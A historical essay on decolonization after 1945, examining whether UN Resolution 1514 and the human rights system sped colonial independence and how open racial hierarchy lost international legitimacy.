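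Britain's delegate said his country had already accepted that colonialism, in the sense of permanently subjecting one people to another, was out of date. About 500 million people had left British rule since 1939, he said, while the Soviet Union had absorbed all or part of six countries. He added that 29 territories under British administration had fewer than a million people each, and 14 of these fewer than 100,000. He thought such territories would have to consider their future carefully. Australia argued that physical conditions in New Guinea made progress unusually difficult. Portugal denied having colonies. In the United Nations' *928th Plenary Meeting* (1960), one speaker objected to the Ghanaian delegate's hope that "the Portuguese nation should be dismembered".

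The United States abstained largely as a favour to Britain. On 9 December Macmillan telegraphed President Eisenhower and urged him at least to abstain on the resolution, which Macmillan called "monstrous". The American delegate had praised the draft for condemning colonialism "in all its manifestations" because he could apply that wording, which had satisfied both sides at Bandung, to the Soviet Union. After the vote Zelma George, a Black member of his delegation, stood up and applauded.

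New Zealand had also planned to abstain, but under Canadian influence it decided at the last minute to vote in favour. Macmillan wrote "terrible" on the telegram that brought the news. New Zealand and Australia had been Britain's only supporters at the United Nations over Suez. New Zealand may have voted in favour out of conviction, to please the new majority, or because it was already preparing Western Samoa for independence and had little to lose.

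The declaration would have passed without the seventeen new members, since at least 72 other states voted for it and none voted against. But the new members had helped to sponsor the text, and their numbers made it harder to oppose. The lack of opposing votes is weak evidence of agreement, since Portugal and South Africa abstained and later fought to keep African territory.

In November 1961 the Assembly voted 97 to 0 to set up a special committee to follow up on the declaration. Only four members abstained this time, and the United States, now under President Kennedy, voted in favour. The committee had 17 members at first and 24 from the end of 1962. It could hear petitioners from any colony, not just from trust territories. Resolution 1541 dealt separately with which territories counted as colonies.

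### Whether more colonies left after the vote

Reus-Smit, in *Protean Power and Revolutions in Rights*, reports that the rate at which new states appeared roughly tripled, from 1.26 a year between 1946 and 1960 to 3.86 a year afterwards. He takes this as a sign that empire had lost almost all its legitimacy by 1960, and that this loss undermined the remaining colonial rule.

Over fifteen years, 1.26 a year comes to about 19 states. But eighteen colonies became independent in 1960 alone, all of them before the vote on 14 December. (Seventeen joined the United Nations that year. The other was Mauritania, which joined in 1961.) Nineteen therefore cannot be the total for the whole period to the end of 1960. During the debate the American delegate said that 34 countries had become independent since 1946, and a year-by-year count agrees with him:

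| Years | New states in each year | Total | Still dependent at the start | Share that left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 7 | 94 | 7% |
| 1951–55 | 1, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 3 | 87 | 3% |
| 1956–60 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 18 | 24 | 84 | 29% |
| 1961–65 | 3, 7, 2, 3, 2 | 17 | 60 | 28% |
| 1966–70 | 4, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 11 | 43 | 26% |
| 1971–75 | 3, 0, 1, 2, 7 | 13 | 32 | 41% |

The count covers colonies, protectorates, mandates and trust territories of Western powers. It leaves out Israel, the two Vietnams, and Singapore, which became independent by leaving Malaysia. Including Israel and the two Vietnams would raise the total for 1946–59 from 16 to 19, which matches Reus-Smit's first rate. The column of territories still dependent includes only the 94 that eventually became states.

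The size of the increase depends almost entirely on where 1960 falls:

| Treatment of 1960 | New states a year before | New states a year after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted before the vote | 2.3 (34 in 15 years) | 2.8 (28 in 10 years) | About a quarter |
| Left out | 1.1 (16 in 14 years) | 2.8 (28 in 10 years) | About two and a half times |
| Counted after the vote | 1.1 (16 in 14 years) | 4.2 (46 in 11 years) | Nearly fourfold |

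Reus-Smit's second rate seems to include 1960 as well. At 3.86 states a year, ten years would produce about 39 states, but only 28 appeared between 1961 and 1970. Fifteen years would produce 58, close to the 59 that became independent from 1960 through 1975. If this is how he arrived at the figure, he credits the resolution with eighteen states that were independent before the Assembly adopted it.

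The raw rate is also a poor measure because fewer and fewer colonies were left. The last column of the yearly table adjusts for this by showing the chance that a remaining colony would become independent within five years. That chance jumped in the second half of the 1950s and stayed at a little over a quarter throughout the 1960s. It was higher in 1971–75, but five of the thirteen states that became independent in those years did so as a result of Portugal's revolution. The 1971–75 figure is also somewhat too high because the count excludes territories that never became states, which were a growing share of those left.

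On these figures, the resolution did not triple the pace of independence. It could still have had an effect. Many of the colonies left after 1960 were very small, and several had settlers who were determined to stay, so the pace might have dropped without new pressure. The resolution may also have affected which territories could become states. Britain's delegate had evidently doubted whether separate independence would suit the smallest ones, but Seychelles, with about 60,000 people, became a state in 1976, and Tuvalu, with fewer than 10,000, in 1978.

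### What British officials feared

The papers that Hanzawa found show why the British disliked a declaration that seemed to agree with their own policy. They wanted to choose the order and terms of their withdrawal, which meant keeping the United Nations out. Macmillan feared it would become "a further court of appeal" for colonial politicians, who would then stop accepting British compromises. The Foreign Office argued that if the United Nations had supervised Nigeria, Britain could probably never have set up a federation there, because leaders who disliked the terms would have appealed to the United Nations. Officials saw the same danger in Kenya, Uganda and the Rhodesias.

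Hanzawa concludes that Britain's only workable course was to get rid of its colonies as quickly as it could. The papers he quotes are good evidence that the General Assembly worried ministers and officials, who were writing to one another and to the Americans and had no reason to exaggerate. They are weaker evidence that Resolution 1514 sped up independence, because none shows ministers moving a date forward in response to it. Sierra Leone became independent in April 1961, but Britain had agreed to that date the previous spring, before the resolution passed. Macleod had been hurrying independence since late 1959.

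The growing number of hostile votes may have mattered more before December 1960 than the resolution did afterwards. Hanzawa reports that many scholars link de Gaulle's decision to grant fourteen African colonies independence in 1960 to his wish to avoid a serious clash at the United Nations while France was still fighting in Algeria. If they are right, the bloc helped bring about the admissions that enlarged it. But French African leaders were also asking for independence, and the partial citizenship France had granted Africans was expensive.

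Portugal and South Africa defied the Assembly for years. Hanzawa argues that the Assembly's pressure depends on how a government sees it. British politicians did not regard open defiance of the majority as a practical option, while the Portuguese and South African governments did. That is plausible, but Hanzawa needs to explain why they saw things differently, or the argument will fit any outcome. Britain relied on the United States and had a Commonwealth with African and Asian members to hold together. Portugal had no Commonwealth and no electorate to answer to, and the United States wanted to keep its air base in the Portuguese Azores.

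### Strang's studies of five centuries

Comparing the periods before and after a single year gives fragile results. Event-history analysis, which Strang used for Britain and France, instead follows the colonies year by year. If 60 colonies remain in January and three become independent by December, the chance of independence that year is 5 per cent. Researchers often report the effects of other conditions on that chance as coefficients on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no effect and about 0.7 means the chance doubles.

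Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, estimated the rate at which the West's overseas colonies became independent, without assuming that it would follow any particular pattern. The rate varied greatly between historical periods but hardly at all with a colony's age. This counts against the idea that colonial rule gradually made peoples ready for self-government, because older colonies should then have been more likely to become independent. Strang infers that the main causes lay outside the individual colony.

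Three factors helped explain why the rate of independence changed over time. The first was the presence of a hegemon, a state that dominates the world economy, as Britain did in the nineteenth century and the United States did after 1945. In theory, a hegemon has little use for closed colonial markets because its firms can compete successfully in open ones. The second was the rise of anticolonial argument in international politics. The third was diffusion, meaning that independence in one colony made it more likely in others, both in the same empire and elsewhere.

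Hegemony mostly fits an explanation based on leverage, since a country with a dominant economy can reward governments that open their empires and penalize those that do not. Diffusion and anticolonial argument fit leverage and moral change about equally well. Ghana's independence may have persuaded some Europeans that Africans could govern themselves, but it also emboldened nationalists elsewhere and added a vote against the colonial powers at the United Nations. People may accept an anticolonial argument, or they may find that they can no longer answer it in public. If these conditions prove important in a model, we therefore still cannot tell whether leverage or moral change was at work.

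Strang found a tension between citizens' growing rights at home and the lack of them in the colonies. *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation* traces it to popular sovereignty in Britain, France and the United States. If political authority comes from the people, colonial subjects can claim it too, and a colonial legislature gives them a place to do so. Rule based on a monarch's rights doesn't create this tension, because everyone is equally a subject. This may explain why some empires gave up their colonies more readily than others, but it doesn't explain the surge in independence around 1960, long after Britain had extended the vote and sixteen years after Frenchwomen gained it.

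Spain is a useful case because Francisco Franco's dictatorship did not base its authority on popular sovereignty, and voters could not punish it for keeping colonies. It still gave Equatorial Guinea independence in October 1968, without a war. Hanzawa quotes the historian Alicia Campos's conclusion that the United Nations is "fundamental to the understanding of the timing" of Spain's withdrawal from central Africa. Spain also wanted the Assembly's support for its claim to Gibraltar, which Britain held. In December 1967 the Assembly sided with Spain, against the wishes that Gibraltarians had just expressed in a referendum. A government that kept its own African colonies would have had much more trouble winning those votes.

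## Whether the human rights system drove decolonization or followed it

A decade before Resolution 1514, African and Asian members of the United Nations were already influential in the committees drafting the first human rights treaties, alongside Latin American allies. Reus-Smit argues that their work there helped destroy the justification for empire. The historian Samuel Moyn thinks that anticolonial movements wanted something other than human rights, and that human rights became a powerful cause only after most colonies had become independent.

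### From individual rights to self-determination

Reus-Smit begins by distinguishing two kinds of individual right. Someone who contracts to buy a house has special rights against the seller that nobody else has. General rights belong to people because of the kind of being they are. Anyone who asserts general rights therefore has to say who counts as that kind of being, and the idea of a right does not settle that question. People who claimed such rights for themselves have denied them to slaves, women, men without property and the colonized.

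People excluded from rights have good reason to dispute their exclusion, because rights determine who may legitimately rule whom. They can hold their rulers to a principle those rulers already profess, as the petitioners of 1919 tried to do, so they don't need a new one.

After 1945, newly independent states could argue for self-determination in the Commission on Human Rights and in the Third Committee, the General Assembly's committee for social and humanitarian questions. The version of self-determination that came out of the First World War did not help them much, because it applied to nations with a common language and culture. Most colonies contained many peoples, and Nazism had discredited claims based on ethnicity. The new states instead based self-determination on the claim that nobody's individual rights are secure under foreign rule.

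*Human rights and the social construction of sovereignty* (Reus-Smit, 2001) traces how self-determination came to be included in the planned UN human rights treaty. In 1950 Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia won a vote asking the Commission on Human Rights to study the right of peoples to self-determination. When the commission did not, thirteen Asian and Arab states, among others, asked the General Assembly in 1951 to put the right into the treaty itself. They argued that "no basic human rights could be ensured unless this right were ensured". The Assembly agreed in February 1952, and that December it called self-determination a prerequisite for all fundamental human rights.

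Empires used the standard of civilization to justify giving colonial subjects different rights from citizens of the metropole. The last step in the argument is that this justification fails if everyone has the same basic rights and nobody can enjoy them without self-determination. The United Nations Charter still described colonial rule as a "sacred trust" in 1945, but in 1970 the General Assembly called its continuation a crime.

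The early steps are well documented, but they took place in committee rooms in New York and Paris. The last step needs evidence that rulers, or the voters and allies they relied on, stopped accepting empire because of this argument. Some of the sponsors also probably did not care about individual rights. Saudi Arabia, one of them, had abstained on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and slavery was legal there until 1962.

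### Control power and protean power

Reus-Smit borrows two terms from the political scientists Lucia Seybert and Peter Katzenstein. Control power is the ability to get one's way when one can estimate the risks. Governments use it when they send troops, withhold loans or count votes before a debate. Protean power comes from improvising when nobody can estimate the risks. Its effects may go well beyond what the improvisers intended, and the improvisers cannot store it or keep it for themselves.

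Jan Smuts, South Africa's prime minister, helped write the preamble of the United Nations Charter, which affirms faith in fundamental human rights. He evidently saw no danger in the phrase. He could estimate how many governments would support South Africa in 1945, but he could not predict how later members would interpret his words.

Reus-Smit thinks postwar weakness, superpower pressure and local revolts cannot explain why several empires collapsed at nearly the same time, or why empire as an institution fell into disgrace. He adds that rulers usually answered new claims to rights with force. This further weakened their legitimacy and led people who had wanted a better place within the empire to try to leave it.

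This last point fits Algeria better than French West Africa, where France made concessions and found them expensive. Also, if we can recognize protean power only after it has worked, the concept describes a surprising outcome without explaining it. The new states also had a more ordinary resource, their votes in the Assembly. Clever drafting would have achieved less under the Trusteeship Council's rules, which gave colonial powers half the seats.

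The distinction still helps explain why the governments that wrote human rights into international law could not control how the rules were used. Campaigners and Western states later criticized many of those governments under the same rules.

### Moyn on collective and individual freedom

In *The Last Utopia: Human Rights in History*, Moyn (2010) calls the Universal Declaration "a funeral wreath laid on the grave of wartime hopes". Moyn argues that anticolonial movements were committed to collective liberation through nationalism, and only indirectly to individual rights or international law. The rights of man proclaimed in the French Revolution had also depended on a people having its own state. Modern human rights protect individuals against states, including their own.

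Moyn argues that human rights had no mass movement behind them until the 1970s. In 1968, the year the United Nations dedicated to human rights, students and workers rebelled from Paris to Berkeley, but "human rights" was not their slogan. In 1977 Amnesty International won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the *New York Times* printed the words "human rights" nearly five times as often as in any earlier year. Moyn attributes the change partly to disappointment with other ideals, including the hopes placed in the new postcolonial states.

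Moyn also reverses the usual story of the 1940s, arguing that the Allies talked more about human rights as they abandoned the Atlantic Charter's promise of self-determination (in a passage reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Samuel Moyn on the History of Human Rights*, 2010). Good evidence supports this. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands voted for the Universal Declaration while governing colonies they meant to keep. Burke, Duranti and Moses note in *Human Rights, Empire, and After* that attempts to put self-determination into the declaration failed, despite support from Asian and Arab delegations and the Soviet bloc.

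The declaration still challenged colonial rule. It gave its rights to everyone, whatever the status of the territory they lived in, and based the authority of government on the will of the people, expressed in elections by universal suffrage. Few colonies met that standard in 1948, but France could in principle have met it by giving every African under its rule an equal vote in French national elections. Individual rights thus implied political equality for colonial subjects, but a right to leave the empire depended on the further claim about self-determination.

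Reus-Smit replies that Moyn misreads the word "prerequisite". Moyn takes it to mean that self-determination ranked above individual rights, whereas Reus-Smit thinks the new states meant that people had to govern themselves before their other rights could be secure. Self-determination could be necessary for those rights without being more valuable than them. Reus-Smit's is probably the better reading of what delegates said in 1952, but we can't infer from it what they would do once they had self-determination.

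Part of the dispute is about definitions. In *Testing the Atlantic Charter*, Ibhawoh (2020) challenges the claim that anticolonialism was not a human rights movement, pointing to African activists who used the new language of rights to strengthen old demands for independence. In the bill of rights in its *Africans' Claims* of 1943, the African National Congress demanded the vote, equal justice and freedom of movement. South Africa was already sovereign, so its black majority lacked individual equality rather than national independence. In a colony, people could ask for both in the same petition without deciding which mattered more.

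Imperial & Global Forum (2014) names the historian Jan Eckel as another defender of Moyn's position. Fabian Klose disagrees with Eckel on other points, but accepts in Humanity's *Response to Jan Eckel* that African and Asian leaders used human rights as a weapon to win over international opinion rather than as ideals for their own future governments. If so, these leaders used rights language as leverage, like the rhetorical coercion that Krebs and Jackson describe.

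### What the new states did inside the United Nations

Some postcolonial governments had a better early record on human rights than their later reputation suggests. In 1951 India and Lebanon argued that civil and political rights should come first, because people needed them to enjoy economic and social rights. India and Mexico, along with Denmark, wanted individuals to be able to complain to the United Nations about their own governments. Britain and the United States would allow complaints only from states, and the Soviet bloc opposed enforcement altogether.

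India's support for individual complaints is fairly good evidence of conviction, since such complaints could embarrass India as well as Britain. But India did not join the covenant on civil and political rights until 1979, and it has never accepted the optional protocol that lets individuals complain under the covenant.

Roland Burke, a historian of human rights, describes a decline at the United Nations after the early 1950s, when the delegates who defended universal rights often represented elected governments. Many of their successors represented dictatorships. Pakistan, for example, had a military coup in 1958. The Shah opened the UN's 1968 human rights conference in Tehran, and his sister presided over it. Delegates there treated the liberation of colonies as the greatest achievement of human rights so far.

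Burke and colleagues still reject the view that rights were marginal to decolonization. They argue that anticolonial campaigners liked the language of rights because it could cover grievances as different as a beating by a colonial policeman and foreign ownership of a mine. That breadth explains why the language was popular, but it also makes it hard to credit the language with any particular result.

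Steven Jensen argues in openDemocracy's *Decolonization—not western liberals—established human rights on the global agenda* that influence ran from decolonization to the human rights system. He concentrates on the 1960s, which histories focused on the 1940s and 1970s tend to pass over. The commission had finished its draft covenants in 1954, but the Assembly spent twelve more years on them. Newly independent states helped revive the work, starting with a convention against racial discrimination. Jamaica, independent only since August 1962, proposed the human rights year that the United Nations held in 1968. If Jensen is right, the human rights system gained more from decolonization than it had contributed to it, at least in the 1960s.

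### The fight over colonial clauses

Treaties of the period often had a colonial clause, which let a state ratify a treaty for itself and decide separately whether to apply it in its colonies. The 1948 Genocide Convention has one. Britain defended these clauses by saying it had to consult colonial legislatures first. Without such a clause, a colonial power that ratified a human rights treaty would owe the same duties to people in Nairobi as to people in London.

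In August 1950 the Economic and Social Council referred the question to the General Assembly because, according to United Nations records, it thought work on the covenant could not proceed without a decision. Belgium's delegate warned that imposing human rights at once on less developed peoples might destroy the basis of their societies. This argument brought the standard of civilization back into a debate about supposedly universal rights. Australia, Canada and the United States also wanted to limit how far the covenant would apply in colonies or in the member units of federal states.

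They lost in December 1950, when the Assembly asked for an article applying the covenant equally to a state and to every territory it governed. The committee had taken up territorial application as a separate item in the United Nations' *Draft First International Covenant on Human Rights and Measures of Implementation* (1950).

The result depended partly on who was voting. The conference that drew up the Refugee Convention in July 1951 had received a legal memorandum on the Assembly's debate, UNHCR's *Draft Convention Relating to the Status of Refugees* (1951). Most of the 26 governments at the conference were Western, and they kept a colonial clause. Delegates could make the same argument about universality in both places, but it succeeded only in the Assembly, where postcolonial states and their allies had the votes.

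By 1966 some opponents of empire no longer wanted the article they had won extending the human rights covenants to colonies. According to United Nations records of the debate, the Ukrainian delegate proposed deleting it because no people could enjoy the covenant's rights under colonial rule. She said the best guarantee of those rights was to end colonialism, as Resolution 1514 demanded. The final covenants have no article on colonies, but colonies were not exempt, since a treaty normally binds a state throughout its territory. The episode gives Moyn some support, because the delegates who wanted to delete the article were thinking about sovereignty, even though people still living in colonies might have used an explicit promise of individual protection.

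### Article 1 of the covenants

The General Assembly adopted the two covenants on 16 December 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Both begin with the same article, which declares that all peoples have the right to self-determination and may freely dispose of their natural wealth. It also requires states that administer colonies to promote self-determination.

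The article had divided governments in unexpected ways. According to United Nations records, Eleanor Roosevelt, speaking for the United States during the 1951–52 session, wanted to leave open whether the article would appear in one covenant or both. The records also list a roll call on an American amendment in which the Soviet Union, Britain and Belgium voted against and France and India voted for. Delegates often voted on tactics and wording, so single votes are a poor guide to what their governments thought of empire.

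Moyn's defenders can read Article 1's position at the head of the covenants as a sign that nations came first, while his critics can read it as a sign that individual rights needed a foundation. The covenants did not enter into force until 1976, after Portugal's African empire had ended. Until then, opponents of colonial rule could cite Article 1 as an argument, but it did not bind colonial powers as a treaty obligation.

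### The European Convention in British colonies

Britain did accept binding human rights obligations in its colonies much earlier. European governments signed the European Convention on Human Rights in November 1950. Its colonial clause let them choose whether to extend the convention to their colonies, and required courts to take account of local requirements there. In October 1953 Britain extended it to most of its colonies, including Kenya, where it was fighting Mau Mau.

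The European Convention on Human Rights lets a government suspend some rights, or derogate from them, during a war or an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Britain notified the Council of Europe of derogations for Kenya and Malaya in 1954 and for Cyprus in 1955. These covered detention without trial but could not cover torture, which the convention forbids even in an emergency. Kenyans could not take complaints of torture to the European Commission of Human Rights, because Britain did not let individuals petition it until 1966, and no other government brought a case over Kenya.

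Greece brought a case against Britain over Cyprus in May 1956. Greece wanted to unite with the island, so, like Germany in the League of Nations, it had its own motive for defending another power's subjects. Investigators from the European Commission of Human Rights visited Cyprus in January 1958. By then Britain had repealed the emergency regulations that allowed whipping and collective punishment, which Greece had challenged. The commission accepted that there was an emergency. The governments dropped the case after they agreed in February 1959 to make Cyprus independent.

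The European Convention on Human Rights therefore seems to have made some methods of colonial rule harder to use, without making colonial rule unlawful. It may have made it harder for Britain to stay in Cyprus, but an armed revolt, Greek hostility and the island's divisions had already made staying difficult. France did not ratify the convention until 1974, twelve years after it left Algeria. Belgium did not extend it to the Congo, and Portugal did not join until after its revolution. Obligations these countries had not accepted cannot have caused them to leave Africa.

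### What the dates rule out

Ninety-four Western dependencies became states after 1945. The table gives the number that had already done so at each point.

| Date | Step in the human rights system | Already independent |
|---|---|---|
| December 1948 | Universal Declaration | 6 |
| November 1950 | Signing of the European Convention | 7 |
| December 1952 | General Assembly calls self-determination a prerequisite for other rights | 8 |
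| December 1960 | Resolution 1514 | 34 |
| December 1965 | Convention against racial discrimination | 51 |
| December 1966 | Adoption of the two covenants | 55 |
| October 1970 | General Assembly calls continued colonialism a crime | 62 |
| March 1976 | Both covenants in force | 75 |

Four-fifths of these countries were independent before the covenants became binding, so treaty law on self-determination did not free them. The argument developed by new states between 1950 and 1952 also cannot explain why Britain left India or the Netherlands left Indonesia, because India and Indonesia were already independent and were among the states making it. In this respect, decolonization came first and changed the human rights system.

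The dates are also evidence against Robert Jackson's claim that human rights were a reaction to the weak and often abusive states that decolonization produced. Reus-Smit points out that governments adopted the Universal Declaration and began drafting the covenants before most of those states existed. Jackson's claim fits the campaigns of the 1970s much better than it fits the treaties.

Moyn's dates show that a mass movement for human rights did not end the empires, but the language of rights could still have had an effect before that movement began, because a few dozen diplomats can change a rule without one. Reus-Smit's argument can still apply to colonies that became independent after 1952. But few did so before 1960, and an effect that takes eight years to appear is hard to distinguish from the effects of Ghana's independence, the war in Algeria or a growing bloc of anti-colonial votes.

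As with superpower pressure, cabinet papers would be the best test. They would support the treaties' influence if they showed, for example, a colonial secretary in 1959 bringing independence forward because officials had advised that Britain could not defend another derogation in Strasbourg or New York. If they mentioned only the number of troops required, or the shame of another massacre like the one at Hola, the treaties would have added little to pressures that existed without them. For France, Belgium and Portugal, the papers would have to show ministers worrying about the human rights argument itself, since those governments had no treaty to break.

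## Why open racial hierarchy lost its legitimacy

Delegates who argued in the early 1950s that nobody's rights were secure without self-determination assumed that race made no difference to a people's claim to it. European lawyers had not accepted this in 1900, and many governments still did not act on it. Officials' beliefs about race, what they could say about it in public and the policies they kept all changed after 1945, but at different speeds.

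### Japan's proposal of 1919

In February 1919 Japan asked the commission drafting the League of Nations covenant to add racial equality to an article on religious freedom, and the commission refused. By 11 April the Japanese delegates had reduced their request to a phrase in the preamble that endorsed "the principle of equality of nations and just treatment of their nationals" and no longer mentioned race.

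According to Shimazu's *The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference* (1995), eleven of the seventeen members present voted for the amendment: two each from Japan, France and Italy, and one each from Brazil, China, Greece, Serbia and Czechoslovakia. The commission did not count votes against. Woodrow Wilson, the chair, ruled that the amendment had failed because support was not unanimous. Days later, *Peace Conference* (1919), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported French anger that Wilson had accepted a majority vote when the commission chose Geneva as the League's seat.

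The opponents did not claim in the meeting that white people were superior. Robert Cecil, speaking for Britain, said that the phrase would either be too vague to achieve anything or interfere in member states' domestic affairs. Wilson said he wanted to keep racial prejudice out of the discussions. Defending racial hierarchy at such a meeting was apparently already awkward, but a government could refuse to endorse equality with little consequence. Japan's own prime minister, Hara, did not think the matter important enough to leave the League over.

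The main obstacle was immigration. The Australian prime minister, Billy Hughes, faced an election and threatened to attack the proposal in open session and refuse to sign the covenant. Other dominion leaders looked for a compromise, but they disliked the word "equality" because it would cover the Chinese and Indians they most wanted to keep out. Jan Smuts of South Africa reported that Hughes might accept a version that left immigration to each government. Japan refused because the treatment of its emigrants was one of the issues it wanted to settle.

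Shimazu concludes that Japan originally wanted equal rank with the Western great powers and an answer to the immigration restrictions, rather than equality for all races. Hara also needed something to show Japanese sceptics of the League. That spring, Japanese troops were suppressing protests in Korea. France voted for the amendment while ruling tens of millions of Africans and Asians. The eleven votes are therefore weak evidence of how many governments believed in racial equality.

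### India's complaint, UNESCO and the 1965 convention

The Nazis discredited race doctrine by applying it to Europeans. Some anthropologists and biologists had attacked the theory before the war, but the murder of Europe's Jews showed a much wider public where it could lead. The victors did not immediately abandon their own racial policies. The United States had fought the war with a segregated army, and Australia kept its restrictions on non-white immigration.

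India was the first government to bring racial discrimination in another country before the United Nations. Its letter of 22 June 1946, which South African History Online (1946) reproduces, protested the treatment of about 250,000 people of Indian descent in South Africa. Most were descended from labourers who had arrived between 1860 and 1911, and South Africa had just restricted where they could own and occupy land. India also cut off trade with South Africa that summer, at some cost to itself.

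Smuts, now South Africa's prime minister, argued that this was a domestic matter, much as Cecil had told the Japanese. In December the General Assembly rejected that defence by 32 votes to 15, barely reaching the required two-thirds majority. Its resolution, *Treatment of Indians in the Union of South Africa* (1946), was mild. It declared that the treatment had harmed relations between two members and should conform to their agreements and the Charter. According to South African History Online, the president of the African National Congress, A. B. Xuma, had come to New York with a multiracial delegation to advise India's delegates, but the resolution did not mention South Africa's black majority.

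Smuts told the Indian leader Jawaharlal Nehru the following July that he could not accept the resolution as a basis for talks. India's supporters tried again in 1947 and won 31 votes to 19, short of the two-thirds they needed. The National Party won South Africa's election in 1948 and extended segregation into a system it called apartheid. Two years later, the UN General Assembly's *Treatment of people of Indian origin in the Union of South Africa* (1950) described apartheid as "necessarily based on doctrines of racial discrimination". The Assembly was now objecting to the doctrine behind South Africa's policy as well as addressing a dispute between two members.

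In July 1950 UNESCO, the United Nations organization for education, science and culture, published a statement on race by a panel made up mostly of social scientists. The panel called race less a biological fact than a social myth and wrote that biology supported an ethic of universal brotherhood. Geneticists and physical anthropologists objected that this went beyond the evidence, so UNESCO convened a second panel from those fields. Its 1951 statement kept race as a biological category but found no basis for believing that human groups differed in their inborn capacity for intellectual and emotional development. The second statement is better evidence of what scientists believed, because the panel that wrote it had been willing to criticize the first. South Africa left UNESCO at the end of 1956, complaining that its publications on race interfered in the country's affairs. UNESCO issued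 further statements on race in 1964 and 1967.

The Assembly adopted the convention against racial discrimination in December 1965 by 106 votes to none. Antisemitic vandalism in several countries in the winter of 1959–60 had prompted the first discussions, and newly independent states made sure the final text also condemned colonialism and apartheid. Under the convention, a law that does not mention race can still be discriminatory because of its effect. But the convention does not cover distinctions between citizens and non-citizens, so governments that joined kept much of the freedom over immigration that Hughes had defended in 1919. The United States signed in 1966 but did not ratify until 1994.

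### What people believed, said and did

Surveys offer some evidence that white Americans' beliefs changed. In 1942 the National Opinion Research Center found that about 42 per cent of white Americans thought black people were as intelligent as white people, given the same education. By 1956 about 78 per cent thought so. Over the same years the share who wanted black and white children to attend the same schools rose from under a third to about half, and it passed 90 per cent in the 1980s.

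Some respondents may only have learned what to tell an interviewer. But if most had been hiding their views, they would probably have given socially acceptable answers to every question about race, and they did not. In 1958, only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between black and white people. White Americans were also much more likely to support integrated schools than federal action to integrate them. Many seem to have accepted the principle before they accepted what it would require.

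Immigration law changed more slowly than the public language about race. The United States barred nearly all Japanese immigrants in 1924. It repealed Chinese exclusion in 1943, when China was an ally, but admitted only 105 Chinese immigrants a year. In 1952 it removed the racial bar on becoming a citizen but kept very small quotas for Asian countries. It abolished national-origin quotas in 1965. Australia ended the last of the White Australia policy in 1973, 54 years after Hughes defended it in Paris.

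Britain, by contrast, was making its immigration policy more racially selective while it gave up its African colonies. Until 1962 people from the colonies and the Commonwealth could settle in Britain freely. The Commonwealth Immigrants Act of that year required most of them to obtain a work voucher, and it did not mention race. But in October 1961 the home secretary, R. A. Butler, had told the cabinet privately that the scheme's great merit was that the government could present it as making no distinction of colour. He intended its restrictions to fall almost entirely on non-white people. Public speech had changed enough that ministers needed to hide this aim.

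This hypocrisy still limited what governments could do. A government that cannot state a law's purpose has to word the law so that it also affects people the government did not mean to target, and critics can hold the government to that neutral wording. But Butler's memorandum is a reason not to treat public language as evidence of moral change.

### Segregation as a Cold War liability

In the United States, racial discrimination was also damaging foreign policy. In *Brown as a Cold War Case*, the legal historian Mary Dudziak (2004) asks how the Cold War and the ruling against school segregation could be part of the same history. The Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* in May 1954, when the government was dismissing employees it suspected of disloyalty.

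Dudziak's main evidence in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* includes a brief that the Justice Department filed in December 1952. The brief placed racial discrimination in the context of "the present world struggle between freedom and tyranny". It described how restaurants and hotels in Washington turned away dark-skinned foreign officials, then served them on learning that they were not Americans. It also quoted a letter from Secretary of State Acheson, who wrote that the damage that discrimination did to foreign relations had grown steadily over six years, that Soviet spokesmen regularly exploited the subject, and that people in friendly countries increasingly called the United States hypocritical.

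Lawyers choose arguments they think will persuade a court, so the brief alone does not establish what the government believed. But Acheson had made the same complaint to the Fair Employment Practices Committee in May 1946, when no school case was before the Court. The brief was also cautious. In it, the government asked the justices to avoid the general question if they could decide the cases on the unequal quality of the schools, and otherwise to overrule the "separate but equal" doctrine and let lower courts manage an orderly transition.

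The Court ruled unanimously against segregation in public schools. Dudziak argues that the justices were receptive to the government's concern about foreign relations because they had been dealing with the Cold War in other cases. This is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the opinion, which does not mention foreign relations. The legal scholar Derrick Bell had argued in 1980 that white Americans would accommodate black Americans' interest in equality only when it converged with their own, and Dudziak's archival work considerably supports his account of *Brown*.

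If the government mainly wanted to repair its reputation, a ruling against segregation might have been enough, even if schools stayed segregated. Dudziak observes that the formal change in law helped the American image abroad whether or not desegregation followed. Ten years after the ruling, only about one in a hundred black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. The share rose to about a third by 1968, after Congress had authorized the government to withhold money from segregated schools.

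President Eisenhower's conduct also fits Dudziak's account. He defended segregationist white Southerners to Chief Justice Earl Warren at a dinner while the case was pending, according to Warren's memoirs. Yet in September 1957 he sent troops to protect black pupils at a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas, and told the nation that its enemies were gloating. He also had to enforce a federal court order, so concern for America's image was not his only reason.

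Foreign embarrassment helps explain why the government joined the campaign against segregation, but people with stronger convictions had already built it. Harry Briggs, whose name headed the South Carolina lawsuit, lost his job at a service station. J. Waties Waring, a white judge from an old Charleston family, dissented in that case, calling segregation inequality in itself. His neighbours shunned him and he left the city. Neither man had anything obvious to gain from America's standing abroad.

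Sometimes the two motives are hard to tell apart. Dudziak found a record of the Topeka school board explaining why it had voted to integrate before the ruling, according to Emory Law, where she teaches. A member said that segregation was "not an American practice". He may have meant that it was wrong, or that it looked bad in a decade when schoolteachers could lose their jobs for "un-American" activity. Anti-communism also weakened the reformers. Klotz notes in *Norms reconstituting interests* that it had inhibited black Americans who campaigned on African issues.

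### How apartheid outlasted its public defence

From 1959 South Africa's government also increasingly described apartheid as "separate development", under which each African people would govern itself in its own homeland. In 1976 Transkei became the first homeland to receive nominal independence. That October the General Assembly rejected it by 134 votes to none, with only the United States abstaining, and no country except South Africa recognized the new state. The governing National Party had copied the language of decolonization to preserve white rule, which suggests that it no longer expected outsiders to accept an open claim of racial superiority.

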